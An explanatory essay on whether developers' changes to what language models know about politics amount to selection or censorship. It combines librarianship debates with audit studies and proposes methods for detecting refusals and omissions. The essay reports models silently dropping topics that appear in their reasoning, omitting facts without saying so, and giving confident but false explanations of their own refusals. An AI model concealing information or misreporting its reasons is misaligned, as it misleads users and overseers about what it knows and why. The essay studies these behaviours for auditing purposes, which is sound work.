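# Selection or censorship? Judging deliberate changes to what an AI model knows about politics

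## What librarians and model developers choose, and why the choice is disputed

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to find out about politics, such as who won an election, what a party proposes, or what happened in a contested episode of a country's past. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that around 13% of eligible British voters may have used conversational AI to help them decide how to vote. A model's political knowledge is what it can state about governments, parties, leaders, elections, policies and contested political history. This knowledge depends on the developer's decisions about what text the model learns from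 and how it answers.

Some of these decisions deliberately change political content, and people disagree about what to call them. In 2023, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab wrote that one could see the safety restrictions on chatbots as a form of censorship or as "AI Librarianship" that guides users through a vast collection. Librarians have had much the same argument about books since at least the 1950s.

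### Selection, censorship, weeding and reconsideration

In *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953), the American librarian Lester Asheim observed that no library in the world could house even one copy of every printed publication. He looked for censorship in the reasons for a rejection, since the rejection alone could not show it. In *Censorship and Selection*, Bixler (1956) described a library's collection as the result of the librarian's performance "as selector (or as censor)". He also thought that the job took courage to reject as well as to buy.

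Selection means choosing what to include by stated standards of value and relevance, knowing there isn't room for everything. A public library that can afford four new books on taxation buys the four that best fit its written policy, perhaps the most current ones. Censorship means excluding material to keep people from the ideas or facts in it. The American Library Association's *Intellectual Freedom and Censorship Q & A* gives the example of a public library whose staff decide against a popular title because they personally object to its content or author. A reader who finds a book missing from the shelf can't tell from its absence which of these reasons kept it out.

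Libraries also routinely remove worn, outdated or unused items, a practice called weeding. A sample policy in the American Library Association's *Collection Maintenance and Weeding* gives the example of once-popular novels that nobody now borrows. *Collection Maintenance and Weeding* also warns librarians not to use weeding to get rid of controversial material. Yet some academic libraries use a checklist called MUSTIE (misleading, ugly, superseded, trivial, irrelevant, and obtained elsewhere), and a librarian who withdraws a book as misleading has judged the book's claims.

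Reconsideration is the formal review, at someone's request, of a decision to include or exclude something. A parent might ask a school library to remove Toni Morrison's novel *The Bluest Eye*, one of the books Americans most often try to have removed. The parent fills in a form, and a committee compares the book with the library's selection policy. The American Library Association's *Challenge Support* recommends that committee members set aside their personal beliefs. Under its recommended process, an appeal may lead to a public hearing before the governing board. The association's *Reconsideration* (2018) adds that librarians should defend the principles of intellectual freedom "rather than the materials".

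Definitions of censorship differ. *Challenge Support* defines it as a change in access to a work, based on the work's content, by a governing authority or its representatives. Read literally, that would cover a librarian who withdraws a medical guide because it gives dangerous doses. The American Library Association's *First Amendment and Censorship* defines it more loosely, as the suppression of ideas and information that some people find objectionable or dangerous. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, which tested Chinese models, counts only restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out, so a developer acting on its own initiative could never be a censor. A definition based on purpose would cover a developer that hides embarrassing facts without a government order, but not the librarian who withdraws the faulty medical guide. However,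 purposes are hard to observe. Such a definition is also not a legal test, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains government and leaves private companies free to decide what they carry.

### How a model comes to state a political fact

When a chatbot tells a user who won a particular election, the answer comes from its training text. Most of that text usually comes from the web, and no developer uses the web as it stands. The Beam team started with 245 billion raw web pages. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), every filtering decision was a trade-off between the quality and quantity of text, and one common family of filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the material in each of the scientific, programming and mathematical parts of the collection. In *CuraWeb* (2026), removing exact duplicates reduced the dataset from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4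 billion, and a blacklist of spam and adult sites removed another 2.3 billion.

Such filters have no political aim, but they can affect groups unevenly. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four training-data filters over sentences from a web crawl. Among the sentences that at least one filter flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. Two linguistics students who read a sample of 500 sentences would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Two readers are a small number, and they sometimes disagreed with each other, but their judgments differed widely from the filters' results.

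Developers also decide how often a model meets the text that survives. They give each source a share of the training mix, and the share determines how many times, on average, the model goes through that source:

passes = (source's share × tokens used in training) ÷ tokens in the source

*OPEN-1B* (2026) documents a small model's training in full. The mix held about 450 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training run used 400 billion. The developers weighted each source in proportion to its size, so any given article had roughly an 89% chance of appearing, and no document appeared twice. Halving the weight of one small source would have cut that chance to about 44% for its articles. The term "data filtering" covers both removing documents and reducing their weight. Weights can also be increased. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers set a target proportion for each topic and repeated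 the text they rated highest up to seven times.

A model retains facts better when they appear often in its training data. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in more than fifty training documents as on questions whose answers appeared in one to five. Giving a source less weight should therefore reduce a model's knowledge most where few other sources report the same thing, and little where hundreds do.

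A model that has finished this stage can continue a passage of text, but it is poor at holding a conversation. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it answers. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. If those people favour cautious answers about elections, the model will tend to give cautious answers too.

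The remaining stages don't change the trained model. A system prompt consists of standing instructions that the developer, or a company deploying the model, supplies before the user's first message. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) mentions system prompts that Anthropic used to steer its models away from subjective political questions.

Many chatbots also search for documents and use them in their answers, so choosing which sources they search is another way to control what they say. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, and let them consult articles from state media (news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences). Access to a country's state media moved the answers towards that country's claims. It lowered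 the models' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups, while access to Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8.

Finally, a separate program may check the user's question or the finished answer and block it. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, one such filter, has a category named "Politically Sensitive". Stranisci's team gave it sentences that had passed all four training-data filters. They counted both its "unsafe" and "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, and 22.8% of these were in the "Politically Sensitive" category.

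### What a model knows and what it states

A wrong or missing answer does not prove that a model lacks the fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) reported that three models held more factual knowledge than their answers revealed. It compared ranking candidate answers by the model's internal state with ranking them by only what could be observed from outside. The internal method measured more knowledge in every case, by a relative average of 40%. Sometimes a model ranked the right answer above every wrong one but almost never produced it, even over a very large number of attempts.

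Post-training can open a similar gap in politics. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that, in the models it examined, post-training left the internal representation of partisan differences intact but cut the link between that representation and the output. Data filtering can prevent a model from learning a fact, which leaves nothing in the model to recover. A system prompt or an output filter changes only the answer, so the fact may resurface when someone rewords the question or removes the instruction.

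A model can withhold information in two ways. In a refusal, it openly declines to answer, so the user at least knows to look elsewhere. In an omission, it leaves out or plays down relevant facts without saying so. Some studies call refusal hard censorship and omission soft censorship. Fisher and colleagues give an example close to omission, in which a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools and the model replies that schools serve students between the ages of 5 and 18.

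### The missing baseline

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three American advocacy groups, argue that there is no original, unaltered model, although complaints about political tampering tend to assume one. They were opposing a proposed federal policy on "accuracy" in AI, so they had a side in the matter, but their reasoning does not depend on it. In the strict technical sense, a language model is accurate when it matches the patterns of its training text, which can be a poor guide to the world. The model is also unfit for most practical tasks until post-training, which requires deciding which answers are better. A developer would therefore have no unaltered version to restore, even if a regulator ordered it to.

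The model as it stood before post-training is not an obviously neutral baseline, because somebody chose its training text too, and that text has a slant of its own. In the four main training collections that Ceron and colleagues sampled, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In two post-training collections the ratio was higher, about 4.5 and 6.3 to one, although less of that material was political. The positions in the documents correlated strongly with those the models took on eight policy issues (an average of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This does not establish that the documents caused the models' positions, but the findings make it hard to regard a collection as neutral merely because no one adjusted it for politics.

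The web also changes over time, and a developer who takes it "as it is" accepts the results of other people's decisions. Li and colleagues found that government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. They attribute the last steep rise mainly to publishers blocking web crawlers, because pages from independent public broadcasters fell several-fold while pages from controlled outlets fell far less. State media of every kind made up only about 0.2% of English pages in 2025, so the effect on an English-speaking model may be small, but it supplied 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that the developer's home country also matters, because it affects the languages a model supports and the rules that govern its answers.

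Fisher and colleagues argue that no model could be perfectly neutral, even in principle, because a moderate position is still a position and silence tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. But they also borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", so one departure from it can be larger than another.

That seems right. Limited shelf space explains why a library lacks most books, but not why it lacks every book critical of the mayor. The three advocacy groups themselves accept that individual facts in a model's output can be accurate or inaccurate, and a change that causes a model to misreport an election result makes it worse, whatever the model was like before. A comparison doesn't need a neutral starting point either, because a developer can ask the model the same questions before and after a change and see how the answers differ.

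Without a baseline, we can't infer that a developer censored a model from the fact that the developer altered it. It is equally unsafe to assume that a change is harmless because it targets only poor-quality text. Fisher and colleagues note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, in which case a filter against false stories will remove more from one side.

### A hypothetical case

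A developer is assembling the training text for its next model. The text includes articles from a news group aligned with one political party, and many of them concern a national election whose result is disputed. The developer plans to give the group's election articles less weight, keeping them in the training text but showing them to the model less often. It plans no change to the group's other articles or to other publishers' coverage of the election.

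The developer says its reason is that the group published fabricated stories. It has not yet said how many of the election articles were fabricated, or whether it checked other outlets for fabricated stories. It is also unknown who first proposed the change.

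## Finding what a model leaves out and where the gap comes from

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case goes ahead, and the finished model gives little information about the disputed election. The cause could be the lower weight on the news group's articles, cautious post-training, a line in the system prompt, an output filter, or a lack of material about the election on the web. Nobody can judge the developer's reasons without knowing what is missing and which of these caused it.

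An auditor first asks the model closely matched political questions, counts refusals and omissions separately, and repeats the test in other languages and on other models. Looking for the stage of development that produced the gap makes sense only after these steps. Outsiders can do most of the early work, but identifying the stage often requires evidence that only the developer has.

### Matched questions

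A single refusal shows little, because a model that declines to write a flyer against the king of Thailand may decline to write flyers against anyone. The auditor therefore repeats the request and changes only the target.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) follows this design. The Board is a group of independent experts that reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. In March 2026 it tested ten commercial models from six companies, including Meta, and it published the study in July. Two of its requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. Five of the places it asked about actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, the requests targeted in turn a high office, a named person, a governing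 institution and the government in general. The Board sent every request five times.

All the queries were in English. They came from Australia, so the speech laws of the ten places did not apply to the person asking. The queries went to the underlying models rather than consumer apps, and the Board switched off the cloud hosts' optional content filters.

On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Other kinds of request showed no such gap. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion on a leader or government, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. They refused almost all requests to justify or satirise violence, at similar rates for both groups. General caution about authoritarian countries would probably have raised refusals of the opinion questions about the restrictive places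 too.

The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of the critical requests about permissive places and 59% of those about restrictive ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rates were 0% and 30%, respectively, while Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. These figures describe particular versions in one month, and the Board warns that models change often.

Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern, because it has strong protections for speech yet drew the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the critical requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other four permissive places. National speech laws can't explain that difference. Perhaps some models treat anything related to the dispute between Taiwan and China as sensitive, but the study did not test this.

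Ten places are also a small sample of the world's governments. The Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a confidence interval from 2.75 to 27.1, so the direction of the gap is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. The Board could not determine whether the cause was biases in the training data, side effects of post-training, deliberate restrictions, or some combination. It wants companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, partly because outsiders cannot otherwise rule such requests out.

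Asking for a flyer also tests something other than political knowledge. A model may refuse to write one against the Thai king and still describe Thailand's royal insult law accurately. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* comes closer to testing knowledge, because it used 145 political questions. According to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, the Chinese models refused between 30% and 60% of them and the Western models between 0% and 3%. Western models that answer nearly every factual question may therefore still refuse to write a flyer, so an auditor should test both.

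That study also shows how a good comparison set can help rule out explanations for a gap. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. If this were only because they were weaker or built for a different market, they should have lagged about as far behind on less sensitive questions. The gap was smaller on those questions, so differences in technology and markets cannot fully explain it.

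For the disputed election, a matched set would contain the same questions about several elections: who won, by how much, who contested the result and what the courts decided. It should include elections that the news group's favoured party won, elections it lost and elections in other countries. If the model is vague about all of them, it has a general problem with elections. If it is vague only about the disputed one, the change in weighting becomes a more likely cause.

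### How many questions an audit needs

Small gaps need large samples. Suppose a model refuses 10% of questions about one party and 15% of questions about another, and an auditor wants to know whether the difference is real. The usual approximation for the number of questions in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the true rates were equal, the test would show a false difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. With refusal rates of 10% and 15%, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 questions per group and 1,360 in all.

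The number of questions an auditor needs depends heavily on the size of the gap. Detecting a difference as large as the Board's, 14% versus 34%, would take fewer than 70 questions per group, while telling 10% from 12.5% would take about 2,500. An auditor who asks 50 questions about each party and finds no significant difference has shown very little, because a sample that small would usually miss a gap of five points.

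The formula assumes that every answer is independent, and repeating questions breaks that assumption. The Board collected up to 200 answers from each model about critical material in each group of places by sending 40 different requests five times each. Repetition is useful because a model's answers vary by chance, but five answers to one request give the auditor less information than one answer to each of five requests. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, the required number of answers is multiplied by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3. The auditor would then need about 2,040 answers per group, or about 410 different questions asked five times each.

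A developer testing its own change needs fewer questions, because it can put the same ones to the old and new models and look only at those where the outcome changed. If 7% of questions go from answered to refused and 2% go the other way, refusals again show a net rise of five points, and about 280 questions would be enough to detect it.

### Separating refusals from omissions

Refusals are fairly easy to count. The Board's automatic classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a test sample, even though the Board also counted some evasions as refusals, such as a protest flyer that praised its target. Omissions are harder to count, because the auditor must first decide what a complete answer would contain.

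Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, measured both. They asked 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in as many of the six official United Nations languages as the model supported. Of the 156,486 answers, 3.3% were refusals.

They divided the refusals into three kinds, which hint at where the refusals came from. Some were error messages, and others repeated the same wording for many different people, which suggests a prewritten reply. Both kinds probably came from a filter outside the model. The remaining refusals varied in wording, as ordinary answers do, and more likely came from post-training. For example, DeepSeek answered a question about the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo by saying that it was an assistant created "to be helpful and harmless". Some refusals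 were not deliberate, since a model may simply lack information about an obscure diplomat.

The researchers found omissions by comparing the models with one another. A separate model read each answer and noted whether it credited or blamed the person in connection with international crimes, human rights or the United Nations' development goals. If at least 80% of the models mentioned a particular accusation or achievement, an answer without it counted as an omission. Wenxiaoyan, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, refused few questions about Chinese figures but omitted a good deal about them, so counting only refusals would have made it look fairly open.

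The yardstick has weaknesses. Most of the models were Western, so a model that departs from a Western consensus appears to be leaving something out even if the consensus is wrong. For crimes, the models reached the 80% threshold on only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, too few to conclude much about Chinese politics. The three models that omitted most often (Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude) also wrote shorter answers, which leave out more information of every kind.

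For a single event, an auditor can avoid the consensus problem by writing down the facts beforehand. For the disputed election, these might be the certified result, the main court rulings and each side's main complaint. People from different parties could agree on the list before anyone sees the model's answers.

An answer can also mention every fact and still slant them. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) warns that a model can pass any test based on refusals while steering its answers as far as possible towards one position. It also found that AI judges detected political framing two to three times as often as human readers did. A developer that uses one model to grade another should therefore have people read a sample of the answers.

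### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may contain what the answer lacks. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used it to audit DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives material censored in China, and asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each one. Then they checked how many of the words naming the topic appeared in the reasoning and how many survived into the answer:

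relevance score = (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning) × 100

Twelve topics produced an outright refusal, either an error message or a blank reply. For six times as many topics (72, about 11% of the total), the model's reasoning dealt with the topic but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Most of these 72 topics concerned criticism of the Chinese government or its leaders, or calls for collective action.

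To look for missing content in the other answers, Qiu and colleagues also gave DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated the text it produced as the expected answer. On 286 topics about specific events, the word for "transparency" appeared in the expected answer but not the real one 52 times, and the word for "fact" or "evidence" 58 times. However, DeepSeek-V3 is a different model with its own tendencies, so some of these differences may be stylistic.

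The keyword test is also crude, because an answer that discusses a topic in other words scores zero. Qiu and colleagues also used a small comparison group of 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, none of which led to a refusal or a dropped subject. But even if 11% of such topics did lead to one, a sample of 20 would include no cases about one time in ten. The relevance scores give better support, since they were significantly lower for the sensitive topics, for both specific events and broader themes.

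Despite these limits, a model's reasoning is useful evidence about where a gap comes from. If a model discusses a protest in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer, the cause can't be a lack of training text about the protest. It must be something later in the process, though the comparison doesn't show whether it was post-training or a separate filter. The inference does not work in reverse. The model refused or dropped the subject in about a quarter of the topics on Chinese history, yet its answers on history closely matched the expected ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may have strayed from the question in those cases, perhaps because of the training data.

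### Gaps the developer did not choose

Asking a model the same question in several languages can reveal a policy aimed at a particular audience. Noels and colleagues found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, which is consistent with moderation designed for domestic users. But such a policy does not explain why Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages, since neither model was available in mainland China.

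The models may have inherited the gap from their training data, without anyone at the developer making a decision about politics. Censors delete posts, and writers avoid subjects that could get them into trouble. Web crawlers then collect what is left, and models learn from it.

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, tested this idea on seven Western models. They first searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, for pages from 326 websites known to follow Chinese censorship rules, and found pages from 325. They then used the fact that Chinese has two scripts. Mainland China mainly uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong mainly use Traditional ones. A question can have the same words and grammar in both, so differences in translation should not affect the answers.

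The questions covered keywords that trigger censorship on the Chinese internet, people detained for political reasons, and other sensitive subjects. Another 491 ordinary nouns served as a control. Answers in Simplified and Traditional characters sometimes differed sharply. When asked in Simplified characters about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, ChatGPT described festivals and dancing and ended with "some tense relations" with the Han majority. Its answer in Traditional characters described camps, surveillance and genocide.

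To measure this at scale, Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish articles in Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia subject to censorship, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. For four of the seven models, Simplified answers resembled the censored encyclopedia significantly more often than Traditional answers did. Llama 3.2 also showed a significant difference on the ordinary nouns, so censorship may not explain its result. The other three were GPT-4o and two Gemini models. For the two Claude models, the classifier labeled more of the Traditional answers as censored.

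The refusals don't fit the hypothesis well either. The seven models together refused 9,835 times in Traditional characters and 7,850 times in Simplified, although one would expect inherited censorship to cause more refusals in Simplified. Ahmed and colleagues treated a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, which seems too lenient a test. They acknowledge that they could not see the training data and that cultural differences between the regions might explain some of their findings. Inheritance is a plausible explanation for some of these models, but the study does not prove it.

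Governments can also shape the web by publishing more than others do. Li and colleagues compared English-language state media from Russia and Ukraine and found that the Russian outlets covered international affairs broadly while the Ukrainian ones concentrated on Ukraine. If a model is trained on both, its training data may therefore include the Russian government's view of events in a third country far more often than the Ukrainian government's.

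A developer that knows about such a distortion must decide what to do about it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda from its training text. The paper argues that Russian web text on certain topics tends to reflect a single official viewpoint because of "legal suppression of the alternatives". The model could have absorbed the effects of Russian law if the text had been left alone, but filtering it was a deliberate political change that needs its own justification. An inherited gap is not evidence that a developer meant to hide anything, though the developer has less excuse for the gap once an audit has identified it.

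### What harm-reduction filters remove

Developers also create gaps by accident when they filter training text for other purposes. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and tested seven filters that developers use to remove harmful or poor-quality text. They applied the filters to five samples of about 103,000 English web documents each and counted the mentions of real people that the filters removed.

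The share of mentions removed varied widely between filters. Three classifiers that look for abusive language each removed less than 1%. A list of mainly sexual words removed 2.3% of mentions of Western men and 4.2% of mentions of Western women. Filters that keep text resembling an approved collection removed much more. One that used Wikipedia as its model of quality removed 15.1% of mentions of Western men, and one that used pages popular on Reddit removed 44.6%. Both removed a smaller share of the mentions of women than of men, so which group loses more can depend on the filter.

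A filter's purpose is also a poor guide to the subjects it will affect. One filter flags any sentence that contains a term from a list associated with hate speech, and its most frequent matches included "slave" and "blacks". It could therefore remove a historian's account of slavery along with racist abuse. Filters with the same aim may also flag different sentences. One abuse classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another had flagged.

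Politicians were among the men whose mentions the harm filters removed most often, but they were also among the men mentioned most often, so the experiment gives no evidence that the filters singled them out. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't train a model on the filtered text, so the percentages describe what the filters remove from the data, not what a model fails to learn.

Outsiders can rarely run such a check on a real model. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent technical reports tend to describe filters in general terms, without providing the code or the filtered data. Reports on ten of the models they list, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filtering of harmful text. The developers may have done none, or they may have done some without reporting it.

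The developer in the hypothetical case should count how many election articles its ordinary filters remove before it changes the articles' weight. A filter for violent language might already have removed many reports of unrest after the vote, from every publisher. The new weighting would then widen a gap that nobody had noticed.

### Tracing a gap to a stage

An auditor can use these results to narrow down the cause. The signs below are clues, not proof, because two stages can produce the same behaviour and several may contribute at once.

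| What the auditor sees | Where the gap probably arose | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| An error message, or identical wording in reply to different questions | A filter outside the model | Ask again with the filter off, or run a copy of the model without it |
| A refusal whose wording varies from one attempt to the next | Post-training or the system prompt | Remove the system prompt, then compare the model before and after post-training |
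| A fact that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer | Post-training, the system prompt or a filter | Change one of these at a time |
| A fact that never appears, however the auditor words the question | The training text | Search the text before and after filtering |

Changing only one thing at a time is hard. Noels and colleagues ran Gemini with its adjustable safety filters off and again with them at their default setting, and the default run produced far more error messages. But the two runs also used different versions of Gemini, so the filters were not the only difference. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* adds that a model may behave differently when downloaded than when used through the company's own service, so an audit of one does not establish how the other behaves.

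The consistency of a pattern can also suggest where it comes from. In the Oversight Board's study, some models declined to give political opinions about almost any government, whether or not its laws restricted speech. The Board thought developers had probably designed them that way, and noted that Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed. It suspected that weaker, patchier differences between countries more likely came from associations in the training text.

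The hardest distinction to make is between a model that never learned a fact and one that learned it but does not state it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) compared models trained on text filtered to remove material about dangerous biology with models that had learned the material and received safeguards afterwards. Further training on the subject undid the safeguards fairly easily, while the filtered models resisted it for much longer. However, a filtered model could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt.

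These findings suggest two tests for political facts. The auditor can paste a reliable article about the election into the prompt and ask the question again. A model that lacked the information should now give it, whereas one trained to avoid the subject may still avoid it. An auditor with access to the model itself can also train it briefly on related material. If the missing facts return quickly, including some that were not in the new material, the model had probably learned them already.

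Filtering may work differently for political facts than for biology. Technical instructions appear in a limited number of specialised documents, while the result of a national election turns up in biographies, budget reports and sports columns. A model could also infer who won from who took office. Filtering would therefore probably remove the main outcome less completely than a detail that only a few outlets reported, such as irregularities in one district. When filtering does succeed, restoring the knowledge may require much more training.

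Unlike an outside auditor, the developer in the hypothetical case can train two small models that differ only in the weight given to the news group's election articles. If both answer the matched questions equally well, the change probably won't much reduce what the full model knows, though it may affect a larger model somewhat differently. If the finished model openly refuses to discuss the election, the weighting is probably not the cause. Training on fewer articles about a subject should make a model less informed, but there is no obvious reason it would make the model refuse to discuss it.

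### The model's explanation of its own refusal

Asking a model why it refused does not replace this work, because the answer can sound authoritative and still be wrong. When the Oversight Board asked Claude Sonnet 4 for protest flyers against Xi Jinping, the model refused all five times, once saying that it could not criticise him "or any other political leader" in that way. It also refused four of five requests about Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and one reply stated that the rule applied "regardless of country". Yet it produced the flyer every time the target was Donald Trump or King Charles, so the refusals did not come from a rule that covered every leader.

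A model generates its explanation the way it generates all its text, by producing words that fit the conversation. It has no record of which documents its developer filtered out or what instructions the people rating its answers received. Its training data may include news stories about chatbots and politics, and it can assemble a believable account from those. The Board therefore treats such explanations as clues to a model's data and training, and warns that users may take them for fact.

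The same caution applies to the written reasoning that Qiu and colleagues used. If a fact appears in the reasoning, the model is able to produce it, but a statement in the reasoning that a certain law or company policy forbids mentioning the fact needs separate evidence.

An auditor can still test a model's explanation. Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the king of Thailand and cited the country's royal insult laws, although the request came from Australia. If those laws cause the refusals, the model should also refuse to criticise monarchs in other countries that enforce similar laws, and comply for monarchs in countries that don't. The Board's results fit that prediction: the model refused all five requests for a flyer against the king of Cambodia and granted all five against King Charles. This makes an association with the laws more plausible, but only Google's own records could settle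 whether the model learned it from its training text or someone at the company put it there.

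## Testing the reasons for an exclusion

Suppose an audit traces the gap in the hypothetical case to the lower weight on the news group's election articles. The auditor knows what the developer did, but whether that was selection or censorship depends on the developer's reasons and how the developer applied them. Asheim tried to separate a selector's reasons from a censor's in his 1953 essay. He knew that librarians had a stake in the answer, and he summed up the attitude he wanted to get past as "I select but he censors."

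### Three distinctions that fail

Asheim imagined a reader who can't get James Joyce's novel *Ulysses* from the library. Customs may have kept the book out of the United States, a local pressure group may have forced it off the shelves, or the librarian may have decided not to buy it. The reader goes without the book in all three cases, so there needs to be a reason for calling only the librarian's decision selection.

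Customs has the law behind it, whereas the librarian only declines to circulate the book and leaves readers free to find it elsewhere. But legal force does not seem necessary for censorship, because most people would call the pressure group a censor even though it has no legal power either.

Another proposed difference between a pressure group and a librarian is reach. The group wants the book out of every institution in town, while the librarian controls only one. Asheim replied that in many towns the library is the only real source of books. Judging by reach also gives the wrong answer in easy cases. By that test, a small-town library that didn't buy an expensive scholarly book would be a censor, while a large city library that rejected a book of minority political opinion would not.

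Librarians could also point to their stated standards. They often cited limited money and space, but Asheim admitted that librarians would reject some books even if money were no problem. They based those rejections on standards such as the author's sincerity, literary quality, the likely effect on readers and the customs of the community, all of which censors appeal to as well. Readers tend to find a view more sincere when they agree with it, and the customs of the community would have kept out many classics when they were new.

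Developers have similar standards, such as quality, reliability and harm, and a censor could cite any of them. Lack of space is an even weaker excuse for a developer than for a library, because the one news group's election articles in the hypothetical case are a tiny part of a training text of billions of documents.

Asheim concluded that selection and censorship differ in motive and in how people apply their standards. He compared a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life with a sadist who does it for pleasure. The patient loses the leg either way, but the acts are different. He set aside cases where the law leaves the librarian no choice. For the rest, he described four ways a selector and a censor approach the same book differently.

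### Looking for reasons to keep

A selector looks for strengths that might outweigh a book's faults, while a censor looks for faults. Asheim pointed out that hardly any work is flawless, so someone who searches only for faults can reject almost anything.

Many training-data filters are designed to find merit. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes a model for English and Indian languages whose developers scored each document as low, medium or high quality and kept only the high-quality ones. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes one classifier that separates high-quality from low-quality Arabic text and another that rates a document's educational value. But Asheim's selector tries to keep a book if there is anything good in it, whereas a developer that keeps only the top group discards many documents with some value. That may be reasonable for spam and badly written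 product reviews, but before discarding political material, the developer should ask what the model would lose.

In the hypothetical case, the news group's election articles may include interviews with party officials, accounts of the party's legal arguments, and reports from districts that no other outlet visited. If the developer's notes contain only examples of fabrication, the developer looked only for reasons to reject the articles.

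The same question applies to post-training. Developers often give written instructions to the people who rate a model's answers. These could list what a good answer about the election should contain, such as the certified result and the main objections to it, or only what the answer must avoid. Raters who have only a list of things to avoid will tend to prefer the vaguest answer.

### Judging whole documents

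Asheim complained that censors condemn a book for single words or passages, so that "four letters have outweighed five hundred pages." In California in the late 1940s, for example, a member of the state legislature's committee on "un-American activities" accused a series of school textbooks of placing "undue emphasis" on slums, discrimination and crooked politicians. *The War on Books and Ideas* (Mediavilla, 1997) describes how a group of librarians reviewed every volume and answered his objections point by point.

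Nobody can read a modern training text that way, so developers rely on automatic filters, which usually respond to a few signals in each document. Even an accurate filter can then remove more good material than bad. Take a collection of 10 million documents, 1% of them fabricated, and a filter that catches 95% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 2% of everything else:

fabricated documents removed = 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 95,000

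sound documents removed = 10,000,000 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 198,000

About two-thirds of the 293,000 documents the filter removes are sound. It removes only a small share of the sound documents, but there are 99 of them for every fabricated one, so that share is still a large number. In this example, most of the removed documents would be sound whenever fabrications made up less than about 2.1% of the collection.

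The harm from this loss depends on which documents are lost. Losing 2% of the sound documents at random would probably do a model little harm. But suppose the sound documents come in equal numbers from outlets that favour each of two parties, and the filter wrongly flags 1% on one side and 3% on the other. The overall error rate is still 2%, so a developer that reports only that figure would miss that one side loses 49,500 sound documents and the other loses 148,500.

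The errors may well be uneven if the filter is a language model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Chen and colleagues, who compared models' predicted votes with the records of the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. They found that the models tended to be left-leaning or centrist and had a clear bias against right-conservative parties. Before relying on such a model, a developer should check whether it misjudges which news stories are fabricated, though these findings don't prove that it would.

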